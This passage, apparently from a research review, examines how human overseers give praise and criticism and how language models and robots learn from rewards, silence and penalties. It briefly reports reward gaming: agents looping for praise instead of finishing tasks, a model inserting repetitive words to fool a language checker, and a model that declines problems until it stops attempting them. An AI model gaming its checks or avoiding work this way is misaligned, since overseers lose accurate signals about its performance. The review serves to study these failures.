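The 227 volunteer sessions probably overstate how often people hold back criticism. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from two online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement, and in the first volunteer study people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards. The 519 paid sessions, from three later studies on a crowdsourcing site, had no such recruitment. Most of those trainers responded to right and wrong moves alike, whether the learner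 looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. (The researchers left out paid sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the moves right, which may have removed some inattentive trainers.)

Across both groups, trainers mainly punished in only 10 of 746 sessions. This is strong evidence against the claim that overseers generally ignore success. The cut-off at one half leaves some room for the claim, since a trainer who responded to 95% of the wrong moves and only 55% of the right ones would count as both punishing and rewarding. Still, a trainer like the overseer in the earlier example would fall in the rarest useful category. The task was also very easy to watch. A trainer who sees one short run every two seconds is unlikely to overlook a success, while someone reading a long report might.

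### Positive reward cycles

Surplus praise makes an agent look better than it is, and it can also stop the agent from finishing its task. If repeating a loop of actions earns more reward than punishment each time, an agent that tries to maximize its total reward may repeat the loop forever, because reaching the goal would end the rewards. This is a positive reward cycle. Knox and Stone called it the "positive circuits" problem in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and traced it to trainers' preference for praise.

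Whether the agent falls into the trap depends on how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.90 now, and with a factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.35.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup is one step away from the table. Its owner gives +1 whenever it steps closer, says nothing when it steps back, and gives +5 when it puts the cup down, which ends the job. The robot can finish now and get 5, or it can keep stepping back for 0 and forward for 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 49.7, so the robot never delivers the cup. More generally, if the owner's response to a backward step is b and the discount factor is γ, stepping back and forth forever is worth (b + γ) / (1 − γ²).

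| Owner's response to a step back | Value of shuffling, discount factor 0.99 | Value of shuffling, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (0) | 49.7 | 4.7 |
| Mild criticism (−0.5) | 24.6 | 2.1 |
| Full criticism (−1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Finishing is worth 5 in every case, so the far-sighted robot finishes only if its owner criticises a backward step as strongly as they praise a forward one. The short-sighted robot always finishes, though by a narrow margin when the owner is silent. A larger final reward would help only if it exceeded the value of the shuffle, and without discounting, no finite reward would be large enough. The owner in the first row uses the same strategy as most of the dog-and-rat volunteers.

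People's feedback does contain loops that earn a net reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to respond to dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. The responses ran from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up what a dog would earn by following part of the path and doubling back through the flower beds. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20 a lap. Seventeen people belonged to a group that tended to reward any move along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing up and down. When another 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them still gave the loop a net reward on the last day. The dogs in both experiments followed a script, so none of them exploited these rewards.

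Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, with discount factors ranging from 0 (only the immediate reward counts) to 1 (no discounting). The reward models learned from 35 of them contained at least one loop that the agent could repeat for a net gain in reward. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created such a loop, because it needs only a few over-praised steps. The agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. In a separate analysis of 19 of the earlier hill-climbing trainers, every reward model led to the worst possible performance when the agent did not discount.

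The maze trainers also adapted their feedback to the agent. With discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer, working with a factor of 0.9, remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. The bias towards praise therefore depends partly on how the learner responds, as Thomaz and colleagues suspected.

Engineers can avoid this problem by having the agent maximize only immediate reward, but the trainer must then guide every step. Knox and Stone also tried sending the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, so that finishing led to more opportunities for praise. In that version, the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Eggers and colleagues propose randomly turning some praise into criticism when a trainer is too generous. Their algorithm detects generosity by comparing the feedback with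 a known reward for the task, but engineers who already had such a reward would need a trainer much less.

A chatbot that receives one score for a finished answer can't fall into this kind of loop, but an agent that earns approval at each stage of a long job might. The loop also depends on the agent treating praise as a reward to accumulate. Ho and colleagues argue that most people mean praise as a comment on whether the last action was correct, and Loftin and colleagues designed their learning algorithms around a similar idea.

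### Noticing failures and still giving praise

The evidence for negativity and the evidence for leniency may both be right, because they often concern different stages of the same judgement. A manager might remember one missed deadline better than ten met ones and still give four out of five, knowing that the employee will read the form. The gap between research ratings and ratings that decide pay fits this account. So do the dog-training experiments, in which Ho and colleagues asked people after each simulated day how good the dog was at the task. The answers closely tracked the dog's real ability (an average correlation of 0.93), so people knew roughly how well it was doing even while they gave treats in a way that a reward-seeking dog could have exploited. They may still have rated the dog too high or too low every day, which a correlation wouldn't show.

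The difference between private judgement and public feedback can't explain everything. The Greek teachers, who spoke in front of the whole class, mostly corrected their pupils, while Sophie's trainers, whose feedback was just as open, mostly rewarded her. The two groups' different roles may explain more. The teachers were running a lesson and commented on behaviour when something seemed to need it. Giving feedback was the trainers' only job, and they sent about 77 messages for every 100 actions. Overseers may lean towards praise when they are expected to respond to everything and towards correction when they comment in passing. This is a guess from two very different settings, but an experiment could test it.

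Researchers can't tell from a final rating alone whether an overseer is too lenient, because leniency can cancel out the tendency to notice failures more than successes. Suppose a system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, and an overseer notices 18 of the bad but only 24 of the good. The overseer privately thinks 57% were good. If they then add 23 points out of kindness, they report 80%, and a researcher who saw only that number would call them unbiased.

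To separate the stages, researchers would need work of known quality, with different success rates for different groups of overseers. They could stop overseers at random moments to ask what they had just noticed, then test what they remembered a day later. They would also need two ratings from each overseer, one confidential and one that the developer would see and act on. They would have to randomly assign some overseers to judge every item and let the others comment only when they wanted to. If the first group praised too much and the second mostly reported faults, the instructions would be a large part of the explanation.

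## The view that silence about success loses nothing

An overseer who reports only faults can still show a learner which behaviour was good. If a driving instructor shouts at every mistake and otherwise keeps quiet, a pupil who knows this will take ten quiet minutes as a sign that the driving was fine. On this view, leaving out praise is harmless because the learner can work out where it belongs.

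Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the argument a formal basis. They treat feedback as a choice among options, including the ones a person didn't take. Someone watching a robot can switch it off, so that it stands still for the rest of the task, or do nothing and let it carry on with its plan. A person who does nothing has therefore chosen the plan over standing still, and the robot can learn from this as it would from a preference comparison, using a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry.

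However, an owner who doesn't intervene isn't necessarily satisfied. A robot that lays the table slowly and puts the forks on the wrong side may still be better than one that stops halfway through.

### A probability model of silence

Loftin and colleagues, who ran the dog-and-rat experiments, modelled what silence means. The trainer first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it; if it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise criticises it. If the trainer never misjudges, the noticing rates are s = 1 − μ+ and f = 1 − μ−.

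Suppose ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1. This is the overseer from the example of 100 answers, with a small error rate added. The probability of silence is then:

- after a correct action, (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86
- after an incorrect action, εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

Silence is about six times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. If a learner that accounts for this starts with a 50% estimate that an action is right, it should raise the estimate to 86% when the trainer says nothing. Praise or criticism is stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of 19 (0.95 / 0.05). But if the trainer judges the action afresh each time, two silences about it multiply the odds by about 38, more than praise does once.

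A learner that assumed the reverse habit (μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9) would swap the two probabilities, giving the action only a 14% chance of being right after the same silence. It might then drop a good action because the trainer stayed silent. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence carries no information. Silence is therefore informative only when the trainer responds to successes and failures at different rates, and the learner needs a correct assumption about which gets more responses.

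### How well algorithms read silence

Many learning algorithms score praise as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that the 0 is ambiguous. It is higher than −1, so the learner might keep the action, but lower than +1, so it might try another. Averaging also lowers the value of a praised action, which falls to 0.1 after one +1 and nine silences, even if the trainer went quiet because the learner had got the point.

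Loftin and colleagues compared their own algorithm, SABL, with two numerical algorithms, one that skipped silences and one that counted them as 0. SABL uses each comment to update the probability that an action is right. In the first volunteer study, it learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numerical algorithms. This result shows little about silence, because that version of SABL treated μ+ and μ− as equal and so ignored silences. Its advantage must have come from how it used explicit comments.

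The second study did test silence, using a new version called I-SABL that estimates during training when the trainer tends to stay silent. Where comments have already made clear which action is right, I-SABL measures how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions, then uses those rates to interpret silence elsewhere. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. It was not significantly faster at getting half or three quarters of the task right. Loftin and colleagues expected this, because I-SABL needs some comments before it can interpret silence.

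Most trainers in that study mainly gave praise, though, so I-SABL was mostly learning to treat silence as disapproval. The evidence for treating silence as approval comes from simulated trainers. The learner had to identify which of 192 possible tasks in a grid the trainer was teaching, and one of the trainers had exactly the habits described in the worked example.

| Learner, with a trainer who mainly criticises | Average steps to identify the task | Average comments needed |
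|---|---|---|
| Knows the trainer's habit | 51.3 | 11.1 |
| Works out the habit (I-SABL) | 76.2 | 14.8 |
| Ignores silence | 190.9 | 37.4 |
| Assumes the reverse habit | Failed in most runs | – |

With a trainer who commented on about 90% of all actions, a learner that knew the trainer's habit needed 46.7 steps and 40.5 comments. With the trainer who mainly criticised, the learner needed about five more steps, a difference well within the margin of error, and almost three quarters fewer comments. This result is the best support for the claim that silence about success loses nothing, but the test favoured that claim because the simulated trainer followed the model's rules exactly and never missed an action.

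### Praise that fades as the learner improves

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, offer a different reason not to worry about missing praise. They argue that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. Once a learner always does the right thing, doing it is no better than usual, so praise should fade to zero.

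Suppose a delivery robot can wipe its wheels before entering a house, which is worth 1, or not wipe them, which is worth 0. If it wipes them with probability p, its average is p, so wiping has an advantage of 1 − p and not wiping has an advantage of −p.

| How often the robot wipes its wheels | Feedback for wiping | Feedback for not wiping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
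| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 |

The feedback at the end of this training is exactly what the theory recommends, although anyone who saw only that stage would call the trainer heavily failure-focused. But the same table shows that silence about success would remove nearly all of the strong feedback early on, when the robot rarely wipes its wheels. Even at 90% success, a trainer who rounds praise of 0.1 down to silence leaves out half of the total feedback. Over 100 visits, the robot should receive 90 × 0.1 = 9 points of praise and 10 × 0.9 = 9 points of criticism.

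In the COACH algorithm, silence leaves the policy unchanged, which differs from approval. Under this reading, silence means that the behaviour was about as good as usual, so an overseer who had stopped expecting anything better from a bad chatbot would also be silent.

Fading praise can make an algorithm abandon a correct behaviour if it treats feedback as an absolute value. MacGlashan and colleagues used the TAMER algorithm to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward, because one small reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. The COACH algorithm doesn't have this problem, since any reward strengthens the behaviour. In separate trials, COACH learned all five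 behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately faded the praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people give feedback relative to expectations by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs took a needlessly long route around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long route, and the researchers compared participants' responses to the first step. Participants responded on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant "do nothing".

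People who had watched a bad dog gave the same step an average of +9.8, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. The first group's average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. A learner that treated these numbers as simple reward and punishment would learn to repeat the step from the first group and to avoid it from the other two.

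The results only partly fit the advantage theory. The alright dog did the same thing in the third round as in the first two, so its step had an advantage of zero, and the theory predicts that people would leave the slider alone. Instead, they gave it the lowest average score of the three dogs, perhaps because they had lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of training. This slightly helps the case for reading silence as approval, because these people kept giving feedback on mediocre behaviour even after they had come to expect it.

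### Brain signals that mark only errors

Some robots learn from an overseer who gives no deliberate feedback. When people notice an error, their brains produce an error-related potential, a brief electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can pick up within about half a second. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed over a decade of research and found consistent evidence that software can detect the response to a single event. The response is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to interrupt what they are doing. Most of these systems detect only errors, so the engineers have to decide what the absence of a signal means. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe two options, which are to treat it as no feedback or as approval.

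Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, treated the absence of an error signal as approval. Seven people directed a robot arm with hand gestures, and the robot had to learn which of three movements each gesture called for. It received a reward of 1 when the software found no error signal in the person's brain activity and 0 when it found one. After brief initial training with perfect simulated feedback, the robot made the right movement in about 92% of 60 attempts. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, had already used people's brain responses to right and wrong actions to teach three neuroprostheses, which are devices that a person controls through brain activity.

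The weakness of this scheme is that a missed error earns full reward. A false alarm only withholds the reward for a correct movement, and Kim and colleagues found that it did less harm. To reduce missed errors, they rewarded the robot only if two overlapping stretches of the recording were both free of an error signal. Even so, the software caught only about half of the errors for two of the seven people. Their robots made six and seven wrong movements, while the others made four or five. These numbers are small, but the probability model shows the problem. For one of the two people, the software found no signal after 96% of correct movements and after 50% of wrong ones. If a movement had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, the absence of a signal should have raised that estimate to only 66%, but the robot received the same full reward as it would have with a perfect detector.

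Errors may also be harder to detect when they are frequent. Poole and Lee report that frequent errors change the average shape of the brain's response, which probably makes the software less accurate. If so, a robot would receive the most undeserved approval while it was performing badly. Poole and Lee also describe attempts to detect a positive brain signal, but note that nobody has established whether adding one would improve learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for reducing the brain's response to a yes or no, which discards information about how likely an error was. A robot that received the probability could treat silence as weak approval when the software was unsure whether an error had occurred.

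### When silence means something else

The simulated trainers watched every step, but people get busy, tired or distracted. The table shows what a learner should conclude from silence if it starts at 50% and knows the overseer's habits. The first row is the worked example, and the next two assume the same overseer is watching only some of the time. The last row describes a hypothetical chatbot user who presses thumbs-down for 2% of bad answers and thumbs-up for 0.5% of good ones.

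| Overseer | Silence after a good action | Silence after a bad action | Chance that the action was good, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watching | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Watching half the time | 93% | 57% | 62% |
| Watching a fifth of the time | 97% | 83% | 54% |
| Chatbot user | 99.5% | 98% | 50.4% |

Silence from the chatbot user is almost worthless as evidence that an answer was good, even though this user is four times as likely to report a bad answer as to praise a good one. Silence is strong evidence of success only if the overseer would have reported most failures. Someone standing next to a robot arm may do that, but people who press feedback buttons only when they feel like it probably won't.

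The danger is greater when the learner doesn't know that the overseer has stopped watching. Suppose the overseer in the first row goes to lunch, and the robot repeats the same action ten times. If it multiplies the odds by six for each silence, it will reach odds of tens of millions to one in favour of an action that nobody saw. Jeon and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake. If engineers are wrong about which options a person had, the robot may learn a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. An intervention at least proves that someone was watching at that moment, so the few seconds of silence just before it are probably better evidence than an hour of silence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier work in which the moment of intervention separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable.

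Attention doesn't help if the overseer can't recognise the failure. An invented legal citation can look as sound as a real one, and then the overseer is equally likely to stay silent after either. Loftin and colleagues' model uses one error rate for every kind of action, so it would give the invented citation the same 86%. They estimated that volunteers misjudged about 8.5% of the actions they commented on, even in the easy dog-and-rat task. They could not measure how often volunteers misjudged an action and said nothing.

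A trainer's habits can also change during training. About 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study began with one strategy and ended with another. One trainer let mistakes pass early on because the dog was "new", but punished them once it had learned the task. Suppose such a trainer ignores 90% of mistakes and 10% of successes in the first half of a session, then reverses these rates in the second half. If right and wrong actions are spread evenly over the session, a learner that assumes one fixed habit will estimate that the trainer ignores half of each. It will conclude that silence means nothing, even though silence meant disapproval in the first half and approval in the second. Loftin and colleagues suggested extending their model to allow for such changes but did not do so.

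Even a decline in feedback is hard to interpret. Several studies have found that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which the advantage theory predicts. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers may just have been tired.

Language-model developers face the same ambiguity when they train models on ordinary conversations. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model reads each user's next message and classifies it as feedback on the previous answer. It is instructed to count moving on to the next stage as positive, but to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. Both rules are reasonable guesses, but they conflict when a user changes the subject without comment.

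Developers can check such guesses by asking some people directly. *Bsmooth* (2016) did this for a search system that decides what an ambiguous term refers to, such as whether "angelina jolie" is a person's name. Workers could accept the system's default meaning by doing nothing, but they accepted each meaning about as often as workers who gave explicit feedback. This held whether the default was good or bad, which suggests that laziness had little effect. But rejecting a wrong meaning for a search term takes very little effort. A person who would have to check a forty-page report before objecting to it has a much stronger reason to let it pass.

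## The view that penalising failures is the more useful half of training

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that a learner can get most of what it needs from its mistakes, which would make missing praise matter less. When people pick the better of two answers, their choice reflects accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking. A model trained on such choices may learn something simpler, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng prefers to ask what is wrong with an answer, because people can check each fault separately. Each prohibition also permanently rules out some answers, so after enough of them nearly all the remaining answers should be acceptable.

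Cheng reports no experiments and concedes that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, which are much of what people want from a chatbot. The experiments that support the view are mostly in mathematics.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to a problem, training tries to maximise

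(the sum of π(y) over correct answers) − (the sum of π(y) over wrong answers).

The researchers trained some models only by rewarding correct answers and others only by penalising wrong ones, discarding the remaining answers in each case. They compared these methods with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that use all the answers. The models trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, writing eight answers to each problem in a batch.

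Training with only penalties required one change to the software, which normally rescales rewards around their average. Without this change, the model would learn nothing from a record containing only failures, because if every reward is −1, the average is also −1 and each advantage is zero.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the first model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved at least once in the number of attempts allowed. AIME 2025 is a much harder competition.

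| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

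With one attempt, penalties alone did nearly as well on MATH as the standard algorithms. Rewards alone also helped with one attempt, but they narrowed the range of answers so much that the model did worse on MATH than its untrained version when each had four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%). On a third test, AMC23, the model solved every problem within 256 attempts after penalties-only training and 92.5% of them after rewards-only training. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems. Success within 256 attempts is useful mainly when something can pick out the right answer, as a program can in mathematics.

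The second model, Qwen3-4B, can work through a problem at length before answering (its thinking mode) or answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the non-thinking mode. It then scored 94.0% on MATH with one attempt after penalties alone, and 93.9% after GRPO. Rewards alone did not improve it. But the model could score 94.5% in its thinking mode before training, so the training mostly brought out an ability it already had.

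The last row of the table describes the researchers' own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight. It avoided the noticeable decline in performance that occurred when penalties-only training continued for hundreds of steps.

In the example of 100 answers, the failure-focused overseer's record gives successes a ninth of the weight of failures, close to the tenth that worked well in Weighted-REINFORCE. If the overseer's omissions are random and silence leaves the model unchanged, training on that record should on average resemble Weighted-REINFORCE. The gaps that made the chatbot's success rate look like 31% might then not harm its training.

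### How a penalty can teach the right answer

A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it samples a wrong word that had probability p. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a penalty lowers that word's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises every other word's score in proportion to pq, where q is the other word's probability.

A hypothetical model with a vocabulary of four words is completing "17 × 3 =". It samples "41", which had a probability of 50%, and receives a penalty. With a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, the score for "41" falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores rise by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "51", 0.075 for "54" and 0.025 for "fish". The last column of the table shows the changes if the model had instead sampled "51" and received a reward.

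| Word | Before training | After a penalty for "41" | After a reward for "51" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (correct) | 30% | 36.7% | 37.3% |
| 41 | 50% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| 54 | 15% | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| fish | 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The penalty does not identify "51" as correct. "51" gained the most because the model already gave it a higher probability than the other remaining words. If the correct answer had been the word at 5%, the same penalty would have raised its probability by 0.4 percentage points and that of a wrong word by 6.7.

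The penalty also nearly disappears when the model is almost certain, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because wrong solutions contain a lot of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. But the same effect preserves mistakes that the model makes with great confidence.

Rewards and penalties are more alike than they appear in the table. If the model is penalised every time it samples a wrong word, the average changes in score are +0.21 for "51", −0.15 for "41", −0.045 for "54" and −0.015 for "fish". Rewarding "51" every time the model samples it produces exactly the same average changes. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, so lowering one raises the other, and in this sense penalising every wrong answer makes up for the missing rewards.

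Real training uses only a few answers to each problem and may make several updates on them, so the two methods can have different effects. A reward for one correct solution lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones the model didn't write, whereas a penalty for a wrong solution raises the probability of the others. This is probably why rewards alone narrowed the range of answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the models' entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, dropped quickly under rewards alone but stayed near its original level under penalties alone.

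Some penalties do narrow the range. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its penalties don't shrink when the rejected word is already unlikely. With the same step size as before, a penalty of this kind for the silly answer "fish" would cut its probability from 5% to 1.4%. It would also lower "51" from 30% to 28.5% and raise "41", the wrong answer the model already favoured, from 50% to 57.9%.

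Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in reinforcement learning on mathematics. *BAPO* (2025) reports that including more penalties on unlikely words worsened performance and made entropy fall faster. Penalties are therefore most useful on mistakes the model is likely to make.

### A tenfold difference, with conditions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, directly estimated the value of a wrong answer. They trained one copy of the language model Mistral-7B on 6,615 multiple-choice science questions from a test for schoolchildren with correct answers, and another copy on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a new question, they scored each option by the log probability the first copy assigned to it minus the log probability the second copy assigned to it.

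Between about 64 and 256 training examples, an extra wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra right one. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one. The original model scored 60.0%, and a copy trained on right answers scored 66.3%. Combining that copy with one trained on wrong answers raised the score to 81.2%, and using the original model in place of the copy trained on right answers made little difference. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't have supplied the missing knowledge, so the model must already have had it.

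Plausible mistakes, such as calling salt water a compound, helped most. But wrong answers taken from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", still raised accuracy to about 70%. Some of the gain must therefore come from the subtraction itself, perhaps because it cancels a preference for common phrases. The method also trains a second model to imitate wrong answers rather than penalising a model for giving them, and the combination can't easily write answers of its own. The tenfold figure comes from one phase of this unusual arrangement, and engineers shouldn't use it to compare praise and criticism in general.

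The finding about plausible mistakes may apply more widely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on it by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then using those solutions as negative examples. This is a problem for human oversight, because plausible mistakes are the ones an overseer is most likely to miss.

### Tests on other models and tasks

Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025) and found that penalties alone were much less reliable.

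| Model | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fluctuated without steady progress and produced garbled text | Dropped, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

They attribute the garbled text to penalties that kept moving probability away from likely words until irrelevant ones appeared. The variety that penalties preserve is therefore useful only up to a point. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) also report in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* that entropy rises sharply when training collapses, across models and datasets, although they did not test penalties alone.

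The evidence better supports the weaker claim that penalties should count for more than rewards. Averaged across five tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO, a standard algorithm, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on all three models. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards worked best at half the weight of penalties. Their own method gained a further 2.5 to 3.4 points by giving extra weight, early in training, to unlikely words in correct answers and likely words in wrong ones. Which successes and failures get extra weight may therefore matter more than the overall balance between them.

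A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right, but answers to open-ended medical questions are better or worse by degrees. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same comparison on such questions. They scored each answer partly by its similarity to a reference answer and partly by a language model judge, then treated any answer that scored below the average for its question as a failure. On one of two test sets, the judge's average score was 0.544 after penalties-only training, 0.783 after rewards-only training and 0.649 after training on both. On the other, the scores were 0.702, 0.738 and 0.744, in the same order. Penalties alone did better on measures of overlap and relevance to the reference answers.

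Zeng and colleagues conclude that penalties should have about five times the weight of rewards. But the comparison behind this figure used only the overlap and relevance measures, which already favoured penalties. It omitted the judge's scores, so it doesn't show that a five-to-one ratio produces the answers a judge would prefer.

The mathematics results also call for caution because some models improve even when rewards don't depend on correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checking, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or harmed them. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6%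 of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a relative of the other models in these studies, also improves when training rewards incorrect answers.

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the rise from 63.2% to 75.7% on MATH is weak evidence that the model learned anything specific from the penalties. Their AIME 2025 results are more persuasive, because the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that test, while penalties alone still raised the one-attempt score from 6.1% to 10.0%. Hamdan and Yuret's results, which include a Llama model, also suggest that training on wrong answers can help models other than Qwen.

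### What changes when people do the checking

If training uses only penalties, an overseer who ignores successes does no damage, since training would have discarded them anyway. Failures missed at random only slow training down. Failures that the overseer can never recognise are more harmful. In the four-word example, the overseer might know that "41" is wrong but accept "54". The penalty for "41" raised "54" from 15% to 17%. If "54" had started at 30% and the correct answer, "51", at 15%, the penalty would have raised "54" more than "51". A program that checks answers against the right solutions avoids this problem, but a person reading legal advice may not.

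Mistaken penalties become more of a problem as a model improves. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the overseer penalises 90% of the bad answers but also 5% of the good ones by mistake. On average, the overseer penalises 4.5 bad answers and 4.75 good ones. A good answer is still much less likely to be penalised than a bad one, so training should on average push in the right direction. But the penalties no longer stop once the model stops making mistakes, which was a benefit that Zhu and colleagues valued.

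If an overseer's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that marked every English answer wrong. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both eventually improved at the task because training still rewarded the correct answers that got past the checker. In a subject where the checker rejected everything, the model could learn nothing useful. A human overseer who strongly dislikes some harmless style could have a similar effect.

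Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that human feedback can also take minutes or hours to arrive, and by then the model may have changed. They studied an algorithm that subtracts a baseline, V, from every reward. If successes earn 1 and failures 0, the model trains only on successes when V is 0 and only on failures when V is 1. V does not affect the expected result when the answers come from the current model, which agrees with the four-word example, but it does when they come from an older version.

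Arnal and colleagues trained a Llama model on MATH, updating the copy that wrote its training answers only every 250 steps. Training was stable when the baseline V was slightly below the average reward, which favours successes. When V equalled the average, all seven runs collapsed, and runs with higher values collapsed sooner. An older model's mistakes are less informative because the current model might not make them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise found that a simple algorithm made another Llama model worse as its training answers became more outdated. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared methods on older answers. The method that favours successes averaged 48.4% across seven tests, against 46.4% for GRPO, although it did worse on three of them.

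These results may help to explain why Zhu's and Tang's groups disagree. Judging by the batch sizes they report, Zhu's group made about four updates on each batch of answers and Tang's made about 16. The later updates would have penalised mistakes made by a slightly older version of the model. Neither group tested this explanation, but it suggests that developers who collect complaints over weeks before training on them should give failures less weight than the mathematics results imply.

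The mathematics models also had to attempt every problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes how a model that is allowed to decline can permanently stop attempting problems.

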